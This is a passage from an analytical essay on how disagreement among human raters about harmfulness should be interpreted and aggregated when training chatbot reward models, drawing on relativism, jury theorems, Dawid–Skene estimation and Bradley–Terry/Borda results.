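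Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average, and they conclude that unstable raters are more permissive. The result could also come from raters who treat whole subjects as off limits. Their scores will have a narrow spread and a high average, even if they are no more stable than other raters. Dropping the "inconsistent" raters might then remove people who judge case by case and keep people who judge by topic, which is a difference in standards.

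The researchers also compared scores for prompts that they considered equivalent, which is a better test. Of the paired scores, 16.7 per cent differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safeguards and 0 to another request for much the same thing. Even these two prompts may not have been quite equivalent, because raters scored one of them 15 points higher on average.

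Filtering can change which passages are analysed as well as which raters are included. In *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026), one person had named a main emotion for only 184 of 1,677 items, so restricting the analysis to those items also meant selecting particular passages. Any change in agreement could then come from the passages. It is safer to check individual labels for errors before combining or discarding any.

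### A stable rater can still be wrong

Two raters may still disagree when both repeat their labels, understand the guideline and can explain their answers. Noise is then ruled out, but either rater could still be wrong. A colour-blind rater who sorts paint samples will give the same answers next month, and may defend them in discussion. Those answers will also be as predictable from past ones as those of a rater with normal vision. People who can support their judgements with a theory can be wrong too. For centuries doctors bled patients with fevers and could explain why in terms of the four humours.

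Researchers sometimes conclude too quickly from stable disagreement that there is no single truth. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates three sources of variation: how difficult items are, how individual raters tend to judge, and which pairs of raters regularly side with each other. In its case study, certain pairs consistently agreed or disagreed, and the researchers infer that the assumption of a single shared truth is "less defensible". But two colour-blind raters judging paint would also side with each other consistently, even though the paint has a definite colour.

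We can tell that the colour-blind rater is missing something because we can test for the difference without deciding whose eyes to trust. People with normal vision can repeatedly pick the same sample out of a shuffled pile, even though the colour-blind rater can't tell it from the samples around it. An instrument that measures reflected light confirms their choices. The colour-blind rater can accept this evidence without seeing the difference.

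Some disagreements about harm may come from mistakes that a rater makes consistently. If one rater recognises the coded language that people use to encourage each other's eating disorders, and another sees only dieting tips, the second will keep mistakenly labelling the text harmless. The developer can test for this by explaining the code and checking whether the second rater then changes the label.

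### What would favour relativism over systematic error?

There would be less reason to suspect a mistake if Ana and Ben could each point out every feature of the reply that the other relies on. Ben would have to notice the risk of fainting alone, and Ana would have to notice the value of making one's own decision. They should also forecast what will happen to users, and a study should compare their forecasts with the results. If Ana's forecasts were reliably more accurate, her label would deserve more trust, whatever either of them valued.

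Each should also apply their standard consistently to similar cases. Ana's verdict would look like a mistake by her own standard if she accepted a marathon plan with the same chance of collapse and couldn't name a relevant difference. How people change their minds would also matter. If raters who learned more and thought longer switched from Ben's view to Ana's, and almost never the other way, Ben would most likely have overlooked something. If they switched in both directions, or not at all, there would be less reason to suspect that either was mistaken.

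Even if all these tests favoured Ana and Ben, that would not prove relativism. An objectivist could still say that one of them weighs the risk wrongly, but would have to explain what kind of error this is, since the tests would have ruled out a missed fact, a bad forecast and an inconsistent principle. Contextualists and expressivists could also accept the results as easily as relativists. To tell these three views apart, researchers would also need to know how raters judge each other's labels.

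No study seems to have collected all this evidence for verdicts of harm.

| Study | Did raters judge the same item twice? | Did they give reasons? | Did they judge each other's labels? | Did anyone check forecasts against outcomes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* | no | yes, in interviews | not systematically | no |
| Li and colleagues | no | no | no | no |
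| Ghafouri and colleagues | some did, in PRISM | no | no | no |
| *VariErr NLI* | yes, they reviewed their own labels | yes, in writing | yes | no |

*VariErr NLI* comes closest to telling different standards apart from mistakes, because its raters could withdraw their own labels and reject other people's. But the raters were judging what follows from a sentence, where most people expect a right answer, and they had no future outcome to forecast. Rejecting a colleague's label also doesn't show whether the rater thought the colleague had made a mistake.

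Researchers could adapt the method to the fasting reply by telling raters who the user is and what the risks are, collecting labels and reasons, repeating the exercise a month later and letting the raters read each other's reasons. They would then ask those who still disagreed whether the other person's label is incorrect, and whether that person has made a mistake of any kind, including holding a false belief. Raters who answered yes to the first question and no to the second would be treating "harmful" as MacFarlane's relativism predicts. They would presumably answer yes to both questions about a colour-blind colleague's labels for paint samples.

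## When does agreement among raters point to a single fact?

People with normal vision agree about which paint samples match, and a light meter confirms the match. No instrument measures harm, so developers usually check a label by seeing whether other raters gave the same one. Agreement is better evidence that the label is correct if the raters each noticed the same danger than if the developer taught them all the same rule.

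### Three votes for "harmful"

Suppose for now that every reply either is or isn't harmful, whatever anyone thinks, and that three raters each get the answer right 80 per cent of the time. Suppose their errors are independent, so one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. All three are right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is therefore right 89.6 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for a single rater.

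A unanimous vote is stronger evidence than a split one. Suppose the reply had a 50 per cent chance of being harmful before anyone rated it. Three "harmful" votes have probability 0.8³ = 0.512 if it is harmful and 0.2³ = 0.008 if it isn't. They therefore raise the chance that it is harmful to 0.512 / 0.520, or about 98.5 per cent. A two-to-one vote for "harmful" raises it only to 80 per cent, the same as a single "harmful" vote, because the dissenter cancels out one of the others. The result also depends on the starting odds. If only one reply in twenty is harmful, three "harmful" votes raise the chance from 5 per cent to 77 per cent.

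The Marquis de Condorcet published the general result in 1785. If voters are independent and each has the same chance, above one half, of being right, then adding voters raises the majority's chance of being right towards certainty (*Jury Theorems*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021).

Now suppose that the three raters all learned the same checklist, which gives the right answer for 80 per cent of replies, and that they apply it without mistakes. They will always agree, so the second and third votes add no evidence, and the chance that the reply is harmful stays at 80 per cent.

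Keeping raters apart doesn't make them independent. They may still share evidence, concepts or a hot and noisy room, and whatever misleads one will tend to mislead the rest. Suppose that one reply in ten repeats a medical myth that every rater believes, and that each rater judges the other nine correctly eight times in nine. Each rater is then right 80 per cent of the time overall. But three matching votes have only an 86 per cent chance of being right, and a majority vote can't be right about more than 90 per cent of replies, however many raters take part.

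All these calculations assume that there is a correct answer, which each rater can get right or wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states this as a condition of the theorems, so they can't be used to prove that questions about harm have correct answers. A relativist can do the same arithmetic with "right by Ana's standard" in place of "right". If three independent raters share her standard, each applies it correctly 80 per cent of the time, and all three vote "harmful", their votes raise the chance that the reply is harmful by that standard to 98.5 per cent. Ben could accept that figure without changing his own label, because the figure concerns Ana's standard and not his.

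### A model that looks for the true label

Nobody usually knows that a rater is right 80 per cent of the time, since finding out would require the correct answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate error rates without them. They were concerned with mistakes in medical records, where the patient's "true" response may be unavailable. Applied to labels of harm, their method works like this:

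1. Guess each reply's true label, for instance from its share of "harmful" votes.
2. Treating the guesses as correct, estimate how often each rater says "harmful" about replies that are harmful, and how often about replies that aren't.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each reply is harmful, so that more reliable raters count for more.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers settle.

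The third step can produce a different answer from the majority's. Suppose a rater who the model estimates is right 90 per cent of the time says "harmful", and two raters it estimates are right 60 per cent of the time say "not harmful". If the starting odds are even, the odds that the reply is harmful are (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4 to 1, or 80 per cent.

Researchers still use the model. *VGGSounder* (2025) uses it to merge people's labels of what they can see and hear in video clips, and *AGORA* (2026) uses it as a baseline for pooling the scores of LLM judges. The model seems well suited to the video clips, because a dog either barks in a clip or doesn't.

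The model is less suited to Ana and Ben. Suppose 40 of 100 replies are harmful by Ana's standard, and only 10 of those 40 are harmful by Ben's. If four raters share Ana's standard and one shares Ben's, the model will label 40 replies as truly harmful and estimate that the fifth rater misses three quarters of them. If four raters share Ben's standard and one shares Ana's, it will label 10 replies as truly harmful and estimate that the fifth rater wrongly flags a third of the harmless ones. The replies are the same in both cases, but the model has to treat one standard as the truth and the other as a defect in a rater, because it assumes that each reply has a single true label.

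In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) tried the model on two sets of chatbot safety ratings in which dozens of people, or more than a hundred, judged each item. The model assigned its answer a probability above 99 per cent for 92 per cent of the items in one set and 98 per cent in the other. It also estimated that when an item was truly safe, raters said so only 50 to 61 per cent of the time, close to a coin toss. Kohli thinks the model wrongly treated legitimate disagreement as incompetence.

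That may be right, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Kohli judged the model by how closely it reproduced the full group's split, and concedes that someone who believes in a single true label needn't accept that test. The model's confidence isn't evidence for the other side either, because it is calculated on the assumption that one of the labels is true. The calculation also treats raters as independent once the true label is fixed, so the confidence will be too high when several raters share a standard.

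### What raters can agree about

Agreement among raters can reveal a fact about the output itself, how it rates by a community's standard, or how it rates under a written rule. If ten people read the fasting reply and agree that it advises seeing a doctor, it almost certainly does. If ten members of a fasting society separately call the plan harmless, that is good evidence of how the society judges such plans. If ten raters apply the two-day rule and label the five-day plan harmful, they have confirmed only that the plan is harmful under that rule.

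A developer can get raters to agree by writing a rule. Khurana and colleagues mention a task in which people label names as places or organisations, and one sentence begins "Berlin decided". Raters may disagree because the name refers to a government. An instruction to count such cases as organisations would end the disagreement without adding any information about Berlin.

Some rules produce labels that hardly anyone would otherwise accept. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell the story of researchers who sorted television programmes by violence and worked hard to get their raters to agree. They succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, describe a rule that treats a sentence about Monica Lewinsky getting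 away from the nation's capital as saying that she is located there. They call this "perfuming" the agreement scores.

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) separates reliability from validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if the result is correct. Raters who all misread an instruction in the same way therefore produce reliable but invalid labels. One of the ten researchers interviewed for the paper had looked for gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. Her team labelled longer passages instead of single sentences to improve agreement. As a result, three references in one exchange to a woman wanting sex counted only once, although the researcher thought that hearing something repeatedly affects people more.

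### Blindfolds, guide canes and missing people

*Harm is not Universal* (Xu, Thieme and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI-generated pictures, shows how closely raters can agree when they share a standard. The team worked with experts on disability to write one set of guidelines on depicting people who are blind or have low vision and another on depicting people with dwarfism. The experts, who were researchers with long-standing ties to these communities, looked for recurring faults in generated pictures and defined six kinds of harm for each community. Two advocacy organisations helped to check and refine the guidelines. The first set rules out blindfolds except in sport, and guide canes being used to stir a pot. The second rules out showing adults with dwarfism as children or fantasy characters.

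The team generated 1,200 pictures for each community from prompts its members had written about everyday life. The experts labelled a picture unsafe if it contained any of the six harms. To measure agreement, three experts labelled the same 100 pictures for each community. Kappa was 0.65 for the guidelines on blindness and 0.97 for those on dwarfism. General-purpose safety detectors had rated all the pictures safe, yet 32.2 per cent broke the guidelines on blindness and 37.5 per cent broke those on dwarfism.

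The experts and the detectors may both have applied their own rules correctly. General detectors check for content such as violence, hate and sexual material, and a picture of a blind leatherworker with a bandana over their eyes contains none of these. This difference in rules doesn't show that harm is relative to the assessor, because an objectivist can say that such pictures do harm blind people, for instance by making employers less willing to hire them, and that the detectors miss this harm.

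The near-perfect agreement about dwarfism was also mostly about something plain, because when the experts objected to one of the 100 shared pictures, it was almost always because the picture showed nobody with dwarfism. Kappa for that item was 0.91. It was only 0.22 for portraying adults as children, though so few pictures raised the issue that the figure means little, and none of the three experts ticked any of the other four harms. Whether a picture includes a person with dwarfism is largely a fact about the picture, but the absence of one counts as a harm because the guidelines list it as one. The figures for individual harms also imply that experts sometimes agreed that a picture was unsafe while ticking different harms.

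The researchers later tested how well detectors handle changes to the guidelines. They deleted the rule against portraying adults as children and relabelled as safe every picture that had broken only that rule. The new labels were correct under the new guidelines, but the pictures were no more or less demeaning than before.

It is less certain how far the experts' agreement reveals the communities' own standards. The team didn't have community members label the pictures, because it wanted to spare them offensive material. In *DisaBench*, where the annotators included people with experience of disability, agreement about chatbots' responses was much lower. Harvey and colleagues identify a separate source of bad labels, which is a mismatch between the raters and the people whose views the project needs. Xu and colleagues also ask who should have the authority to change the guidelines, and whoever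 has it will decide what the next group of experts agrees about.

Shared guidelines don't guarantee agreement, either. The three psychiatrists still disagreed after practising together with the same rubric, perhaps because raters need more judgement to assess "boundaries" than to identify a blindfold.

### Does disagreement show that there is no fact?

For a long time, researchers who built language datasets wanted one "gold" label per item. They took the majority's answer and blamed disagreement on careless raters or a badly defined task. Aroyo and Welty called the belief in one correct answer a myth. They had asked people how a sentence related a group of drugs to a disease. Some chose "cause" and others "side effect", and both seemed reasonable. Aroyo and Welty concluded that outside mathematics "truth is entirely relative" and closely tied to consensus.

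*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) introduced the term "human label variation" for the plausible differences between raters' labels that remain once errors are set aside. Plank chose "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. On this account, a single correct ("gold") label makes sense for "Does this image contain a bird?" but often not for "Is this comment toxic?"

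More recent work differs over how far to take this:

- Kraus and Kroll sort tasks into three types. Counting how often a name occurs in a document has a single true answer. Classifying what an image shows can be well defined and still leave ambiguous cases. Identifying sexist language draws on people's own beliefs and experiences, and here they think there is no single correct label to find.
- Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, argue that developers should preserve variation for its own sake, as an expression of the variety of human values. They cite an analysis of two datasets of preferences between AI answers, which found disagreement in over 30 per cent of examples and attributed less than a quarter of those cases to pure error.
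- Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth*, extend the point to measurements, because somebody always chooses the instruments and categories. In a well-known dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, the compilers put species of unknown edibility in the poisonous class, and later users treated the labels as the truth.

None of these positions shows that disagreement rules out a fact. The sentence about the drugs may not settle whether they cause the disease, but the drugs either cause it or they don't. People chose to label the doubtful mushrooms "poisonous", but the label didn't affect what would happen to somebody who ate one. And a developer could preserve every rater's opinion out of respect while believing that some raters are mistaken.

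The jury calculation also shows that raters can often disagree even when every reply has a correct label. Three independent raters who are each right 80 per cent of the time will be unanimous on only 52 per cent of replies (51.2 per cent when all are right and 0.8 per cent when all are wrong) and will split on the other 48 per cent. The finding that few disagreements come from pure error doesn't change this, because "error" there means things like sloppiness or a misread instruction. A careful rater who gives a risk too little weight makes no such error, but an objectivist would still call the rater wrong.

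Raters who disagree about the best label can still agree that some labels are wrong. Harvey and colleagues point out that anyone can reject "strawberry" as a label for a photo of a tree without knowing the tree's species. Similarly, raters who can't agree whether the fasting reply is harmful might all reject the label "certain to kill the user".

### Do people treat consensus as a sign of fact?

People seem less willing to say that both sides of someone else's disagreement could be right when they expect more consensus. In *Faultless disagreement judgments track adults’ estimates of population-level consensus over adjective-referent pairs*, Foushee and Srinivasan asked adults whether both sides of a disagreement about a description could be right, and how many people out of 100 would apply the description, for example how many would call something a "pretty shirt". Answers to the first question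 tracked expected consensus, but less so for value words such as "pretty".

The result doesn't show that people infer a mistake from consensus. Anyone can check whether a shirt has buttons, and that alone would explain why nearly everyone agrees and why a dissenter seems wrong. The weaker link for "pretty" suggests that people can expect almost everyone to like a shirt without thinking that someone who dislikes it is mistaken.

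To find out whether people treat "harmful" more like "tasty" or "poisonous", researchers could tell them that 95 of 100 informed raters had applied each word to something and ask whether the other five were mistaken. If the answers for "harmful" were close to those for "poisonous", people would be treating agreement about harm as a sign of fact. They could still be wrong to do so, since the 95 might all have learned the same rule.

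### When agreement counts

What a developer should check depends on what the agreement is supposed to establish.

| The agreement should reveal | Suitable raters | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about the output | People with different training who have done well on similar items with known answers | They all rely on the same source |
| What a community's standard says | A broad sample of members who rate separately | Outsiders or a few spokespeople do the rating |
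| What a written rule says | Anyone who has learned the rule | Raters give the same label but cite different clauses |

In every case, the raters also have to be answering the question the developer asked. Aroyo and Welty found that medical experts marked a causal link between haemophilia and a joint disease in a sentence that doesn't state one, because they knew the link was real. If all the experts had done so, their agreement would have been good evidence that the link exists, but not that the sentence states it.

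Known answers are easy to find for some questions that bear on harm, such as whether a dose is lethal, but much harder to find for harm itself. A developer who screens raters using replies its own staff labelled will select people who share the staff's standard, and can then expect them to agree with one another. A better test is to recruit raters whose standards are known to differ and see which labels they still share.

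Ana and Ben would both call the reply about the lethal dose of painkiller harmful. They weigh freedom against risk differently, so their agreement can't come from a shared standard on that question. Objectivists and relativists explain the agreement differently, but the developer can use the label without deciding between them. But if the developer hired five more raters who think like Ana, and all five called the fasting reply harmful, Ben would have no new reason to change his mind, because he already knew the reply was harmful by her standard.

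## What does a reward model learn from labels made under different standards?

Ben can keep his opinion when five more raters side with Ana, but the raters' labels still affect the chatbot. A reward model gives each output one score, so training it on labels from people like Ana and people like Ben produces one ranking rather than one for each standard. The usual training formula produces that ranking by treating disagreement as noise.

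### The same score for doubt and for conflict

Developers usually train reward models on choices between two answers, using the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the rewards are equal, the probability is 50 per cent. A difference of 1 makes it 73 per cent, and a difference of 2 makes it 88 per cent. Training adjusts the rewards so that these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

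Let A be the fasting reply and B a refusal, and suppose that 60 per cent of raters prefer A. The fitted difference in reward is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. This split could arise because every rater finds the choice hard and would pick A six times in ten, or because 60 per cent share Ben's standard and always pick A while the other 40 per cent share Ana's and always pick B. The fitted difference is the same in both cases, and hiring more raters would only make the estimate more precise.

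The developer could tell the two cases apart by asking each rater twice. Raters who were all unsure would repeat their choice only 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while firmly divided raters would always repeat it. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) survey related proofs that distinguishing an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences takes at least two comparisons per rater, and that two are enough given some assumptions about how preferences are structured. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a stricter result that requires raters to rank at least three answers. Either way, the developer needs more than one judgement from the same person. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank point out that the major public preference datasets have only one rater per item or a single merged label, so they can't show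 how an item divided people.

### Training as a vote

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied how reward models learn when raters differ. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions they were following. A rater's standard is therefore hidden context. They proved that, with unlimited data and no restrictions on the scores, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics back to Ernst Zermelo, but the 2023 paper applied it to chatbots.

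Suppose 100 raters compare three replies to the man who wants to fast for five days: the full plan, a cautious reply that suggests fasting for a single day, and a refusal. Sixty raters like the full plan best and the refusal least. The other forty like the cautious reply best and the full plan least.

| Reply | Preferred to the full plan | Preferred to the cautious reply | Preferred to the refusal | Borda count |
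|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full plan | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Cautious reply | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks the cautious reply first, although 60 per cent of raters prefer the full plan to it. If we set the refusal's reward at 0, the fitted rewards are about 1.55 for the cautious reply and 1.24 for the full plan, which imply that only 42 per cent of raters prefer the full plan to the cautious reply. None of the 100 raters ranks the three responses in the model's order (cautious reply, full plan, refusal). *AllotNet* (2026), which models moral judgements about humanitarian aid, warns of this result when a developer fits one reward to the judgements of many cultures.

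The outcome may still be good. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours answers that are acceptable to nearly everyone, though critics complain that it rewards blandness. But a developer who wants a compromise should choose one deliberately, and this one came from a formula for estimating scores.

Later training can make the chatbot give the highest-reward reply almost every time, even if its reward is only slightly higher than the others. In the idealised version, the developer multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(β × reward), where β controls how strongly training favours high rewards, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the three replies start out equally likely and β is 1, the chatbot gives the cautious reply 51 per cent of the time, the full plan 38 per cent and the refusal 11 per cent. If β is 10, it gives the cautious reply more than 95 per cent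 of the time.

The Borda count also does not reflect how much each choice matters to people. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is for low-income students. If 80 per cent of users choose answers that leave it out, the fitted difference is ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39, in favour of leaving it out. Now suppose that reading about the grant takes one unit of benefit from each of 80 richer students and gives 50 units to each of 20 poorer students. Including it would benefit students by 9.2 units on average, but the reward model would still favour leaving it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from choices alone. They also warn that if strong preferences were given more weight,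 a small group with extreme views could dominate.

Random labelling mistakes are less of a problem than differences in standards. If hidden influences affect every answer in the same random way, Bradley–Terry training still ranks the answers by average benefit. Differences in standards don't meet this condition, because they favour particular answers.

The 2023 paper's remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on data from Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, in which some raters' choices were about which reply was more helpful and others about which was less harmful. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25.1 per cent of the time, compared with 3.7 per cent for one trained only on the choices about harm. Ranking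 answers by the low end of their predicted ranges reduced the rate from 25.1 to 13.4 per cent, while accuracy at picking the more helpful reply to ordinary prompts dropped only from 68.2 to 66.2 per cent. But ranking by the low end is itself a decision about standards, because it gives the most worried raters something close to a veto. That ranking would probably count against the full fasting plan even though most raters like it.

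### Findings since 2023

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers before training, which can change which answer wins. In more recent work, Halpern and colleagues explain that this step replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. The full plan wins both of its contests, so it would now come first, and the chatbot would learn to give that reply instead.

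Procaccia and colleagues have proved that near-copies can also change the result. Suppose the developer adds three paraphrases of the full plan to the comparisons, and raters are split evenly between the versions. Each version of the full plan now has a Borda count of 54 per cent and the cautious reply has 52 per cent, so the full plan takes the lead though no rater has changed their mind. Procaccia and colleagues suggest giving less weight to answers that have many close neighbours, which requires deciding when two answers count as close.

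The 2023 theorem also assumes that every answer can have any score. Real reward models calculate all their scores from the same parameters, so changing one score changes others. Ge and colleagues proved that a simple reward model of this kind can rank one answer above another even if every rater prefers the second. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy have since shown that reweighting the training data can prevent this.

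Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how far a trained model can fall short of the reply that would be best for people on average. The shortfall depends on η, which measures how reliably raters choose the reply they value more. When η is large, the best achievable average benefit can, in the worst case, be at least about η times what standard training delivers. Nash learning, a rival method, lowers this worst-case ratio to about η/2, and no method that uses one comparison per rater can do better. It trains a model whose replies raters would prefer at least half the time over any other model's. In the fasting example, that model would always give the full plan, because a majority prefers it to each alternative. The better guarantee about the average therefore doesn't protect the forty raters who think the full plan is the worst reply.

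### What is the rater there to do?

These results treat raters as voters. Whether they should be voters depends on which of Coyne's three roles they have.

In the first role, raters extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to judge. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described their 2022 work as aligning a model "to our preferences", and they tended to turn away applicants who agreed with the researchers' own labels less than 75 per cent of the time. In the second role, raters provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Coyne puts Bai and colleagues here, because they hoped for the "wisdom of the crowd" and didn't select raters for agreement. In the third role, raters have authority. Like jurors, they settle the matter because of who they are, and the developer has reason to comply even if it thinks they are wrong. Coyne argues that such a group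 has to be a random or representative sample of the public, and that the developer has to agree to be bound by its decisions.

Each role can be combined with each account of what "harmful" means.

| Role and account | Choose raters who | Check them by | Combine labels by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension, objectivism | predict the designers' verdicts | the designers' labels, and test those too | majority |
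| Extension, contextualism | predict the designers' verdicts | the designers' labels | majority |
| Extension, relativism | predict the designers' verdicts | the designers' labels, again after any change of standard | majority |
| Evidence, objectivism | are good at recognising harm | known answers and independent agreement | majority, or weights for reliability |
| Evidence, contextualism | apply a standard the developer can identify | agreement with others who share it | a separate result for each standard |
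| Evidence, relativism | share the developer's standard or notice what it misses | the developer's verdicts once the facts are agreed | weights for shared standards |
| Authority, objectivism | represent the public | whether the selection and vote were fair | a fair vote, which may be mistaken |
| Authority, contextualism | represent the public | whether the selection and vote were fair | a fair vote, which sets the project's standard |
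| Authority, relativism | represent the public | whether the selection and vote were fair | a fair vote, which outsiders may judge inaccurate |

Whether judgements of harmfulness and helpfulness are relative to the assessor's standards matters little when raters extend the designers' judgement to new cases, since they put their own standards aside. An objectivist will add only that the designers could be wrong. The question also matters little when raters have the authority to decide, because their decision is binding whether or not their judgement is true.

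The accounts differ on how to treat raters' labels as evidence. An objectivist thinks Ana and Ben are reporting on the same fact, so the developer can pool their labels. A contextualist thinks Ana's label is evidence of what is harmful by her standard and Ben's is evidence of what is harmful by his, so pooling them mixes the answers to two questions. A relativist thinks they are judging the same claim but still can't treat their labels as equally good evidence. *Why Truth-Relativists Should Be Non-Conformists* relays an argument of this kind from Carter. Two people can have the same evidence and ability but different standards, and for a relativist, standards matter just as much to who is right. So Ana needn't think Ben is as likely as she is to be right about the reply, even if he is her equal in every other way.

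Coyne warns that a developer that recruits a representative panel, then removes members who disagree with its staff, destroys the independence that gave the panel its authority. If the developer still tells the public that the panel decides, it also shifts responsibility for harm onto people who had little control. Coyne recommends separate procedures for different questions. Checking whether a dose of medicine is correct requires evidence, designers can decide the chatbot's tone, and a panel with authority suits political controversies.

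The fasting reply raises at least two such questions. How likely the user is to faint is an empirical question. Whether a competent adult should be helped to take that risk may be one of the questions on which, in Coyne's words, "reasonable people persistently disagree". If no independent standard settled that second question, Coyne would not use raters as evidence. Objectivists can accept the advice about dosages but dispute the advice here, since a question can have an answer even if people persistently disagree about it.

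### "No standard is privileged, so average them"

Relativism might seem to recommend a simple policy for all such disputes:

1. Verdicts of harm are relative to the assessor's standards.
2. So no standard is privileged.
3. So the developer should average them.

Relativism doesn't imply that every standard deserves equal weight. If relativism is true, there is no neutral position from which Ana's standard is the correct one, but nobody has to judge the fasting reply from a neutral position. Ana and the developer each judge it by their own standards. As Ferrari argued, relativists already have trouble explaining how Ana could regard Ben's verdict as equally good. The claim that all standards deserve equal weight is a further judgement, which someone might accept or reject by their own standards.

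The third claim does not follow from the first two either. If no standard were privileged, the developer could equally pick one at random or let each user choose. An average is also a standard, and by the second claim it would be no more privileged than the ones it replaced. It would also depend on whom the developer hired, since the same procedure with 40 people like Ben and 60 like Ana would have given the opposite majority.

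"Averaging" raters' standards could mean averaging their limits or combining their verdicts, and the two methods can give different results. Suppose three raters think a fast without a doctor becomes harmful after one day, six days and six days. Their average limit is four and a third days, so a five-day fast is harmful by the averaged standard. But two of the three would label it "not harmful", so a majority vote gives the opposite answer.

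The better arguments for averaging don't start from relativism. One is that independent mistakes tend to cancel out, which assumes that raters are trying to find the same correct answer. Another is the moral principle that everyone a chatbot affects should have an equal say in how it behaves, which an objectivist can accept as readily as a relativist.

### Five ways to use a split label

Suppose 60 raters label the fasting reply "not harmful" and 40 label it "harmful". Using the majority label is the simplest option, and it suits questions on which most raters are likely to be right, but it discards 40 labels that might contain the only evidence of a danger. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, argue that majority voting and averaging can discard the views of the people who know most, and that this matters for objective questions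 as well as subjective ones. They mention models that too often flagged posts in African American English as toxic, and others that failed to recognise homophobic posts as hateful. A merged label also hides how close the vote was. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank cite a finding that models trained on merged labels are rewarded as much for a decisive answer when raters disagree as when they agree.

The developer could instead keep the full distribution of labels, but that doesn't settle how the chatbot should reply. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank suggest following courts, which issue one binding ruling and publish the dissenting opinions. The developer could train on the majority label and keep the dissents, so that it can review them if users do start fainting. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes making the model's behaviour proportional to the preferences in the population. That might add welcome variety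 to the style of a poem, but it would leave to chance whether a stranger gets the fasting plan.

Training a separate model for each rater would preserve everyone's standard, but it would be impractical for most projects. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) mentions one hate speech dataset with more than 8,000 raters, and an emotion dataset in which some people labelled as few as three items. Its method instead measures how often each pair of raters agrees on the items both have labelled, clusters raters who agree, and trains a model to predict each cluster's labels. In tests on 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech, predictions based on clusters were generally better than those based on majority labels or on individual raters.

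"Better" here means closer to the majority's label, which was the benchmark for every method. The result is useful to a developer who wants to predict the majority, but it doesn't show that the clusters represent minorities well. Belay and colleagues chose the number of clusters based on how many people labelled each item, and preferred odd numbers to avoid ties, so three clusters needn't correspond to three standards. Raters who rank every output the same way could also end up in different clusters because their thresholds differ.

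People can read a written policy and object to it, but its principles can conflict. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) imagine a user who feels tired and can't concentrate. Under one principle the chatbot should be accurate, under another it should refer people to experts, and under a third it should reduce their anxiety. Listing every serious disease that could explain the symptoms might be accurate without reducing the user's anxiety. Raters choose a reply by deciding which principle matters most, and the label doesn't record that decision. Buyl and colleagues compare raters to judges, who also have to weigh conflicting principles but must give reasons and follow precedents. The researchers found that raters in two safety datasets had a great deal of discretion and often used it arbitrarily. A developer can reduce this discretion by stating which principle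 takes priority in which kind of case.

Letting users choose the standard would suit the fasting request better than most other requests. The user could turn on a setting that lets him decide whether to take small risks, and he would bear most of the consequences. But a user with an eating disorder might choose the same setting. The policy also works badly when someone else is harmed. A man who wants help with a fraud would choose a standard by which fraud is harmless, and his victims wouldn't get a choice. The developer therefore has to limit the options, and it needs its own standard to set the limits.

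### Can a relativist refuse a malicious rater?

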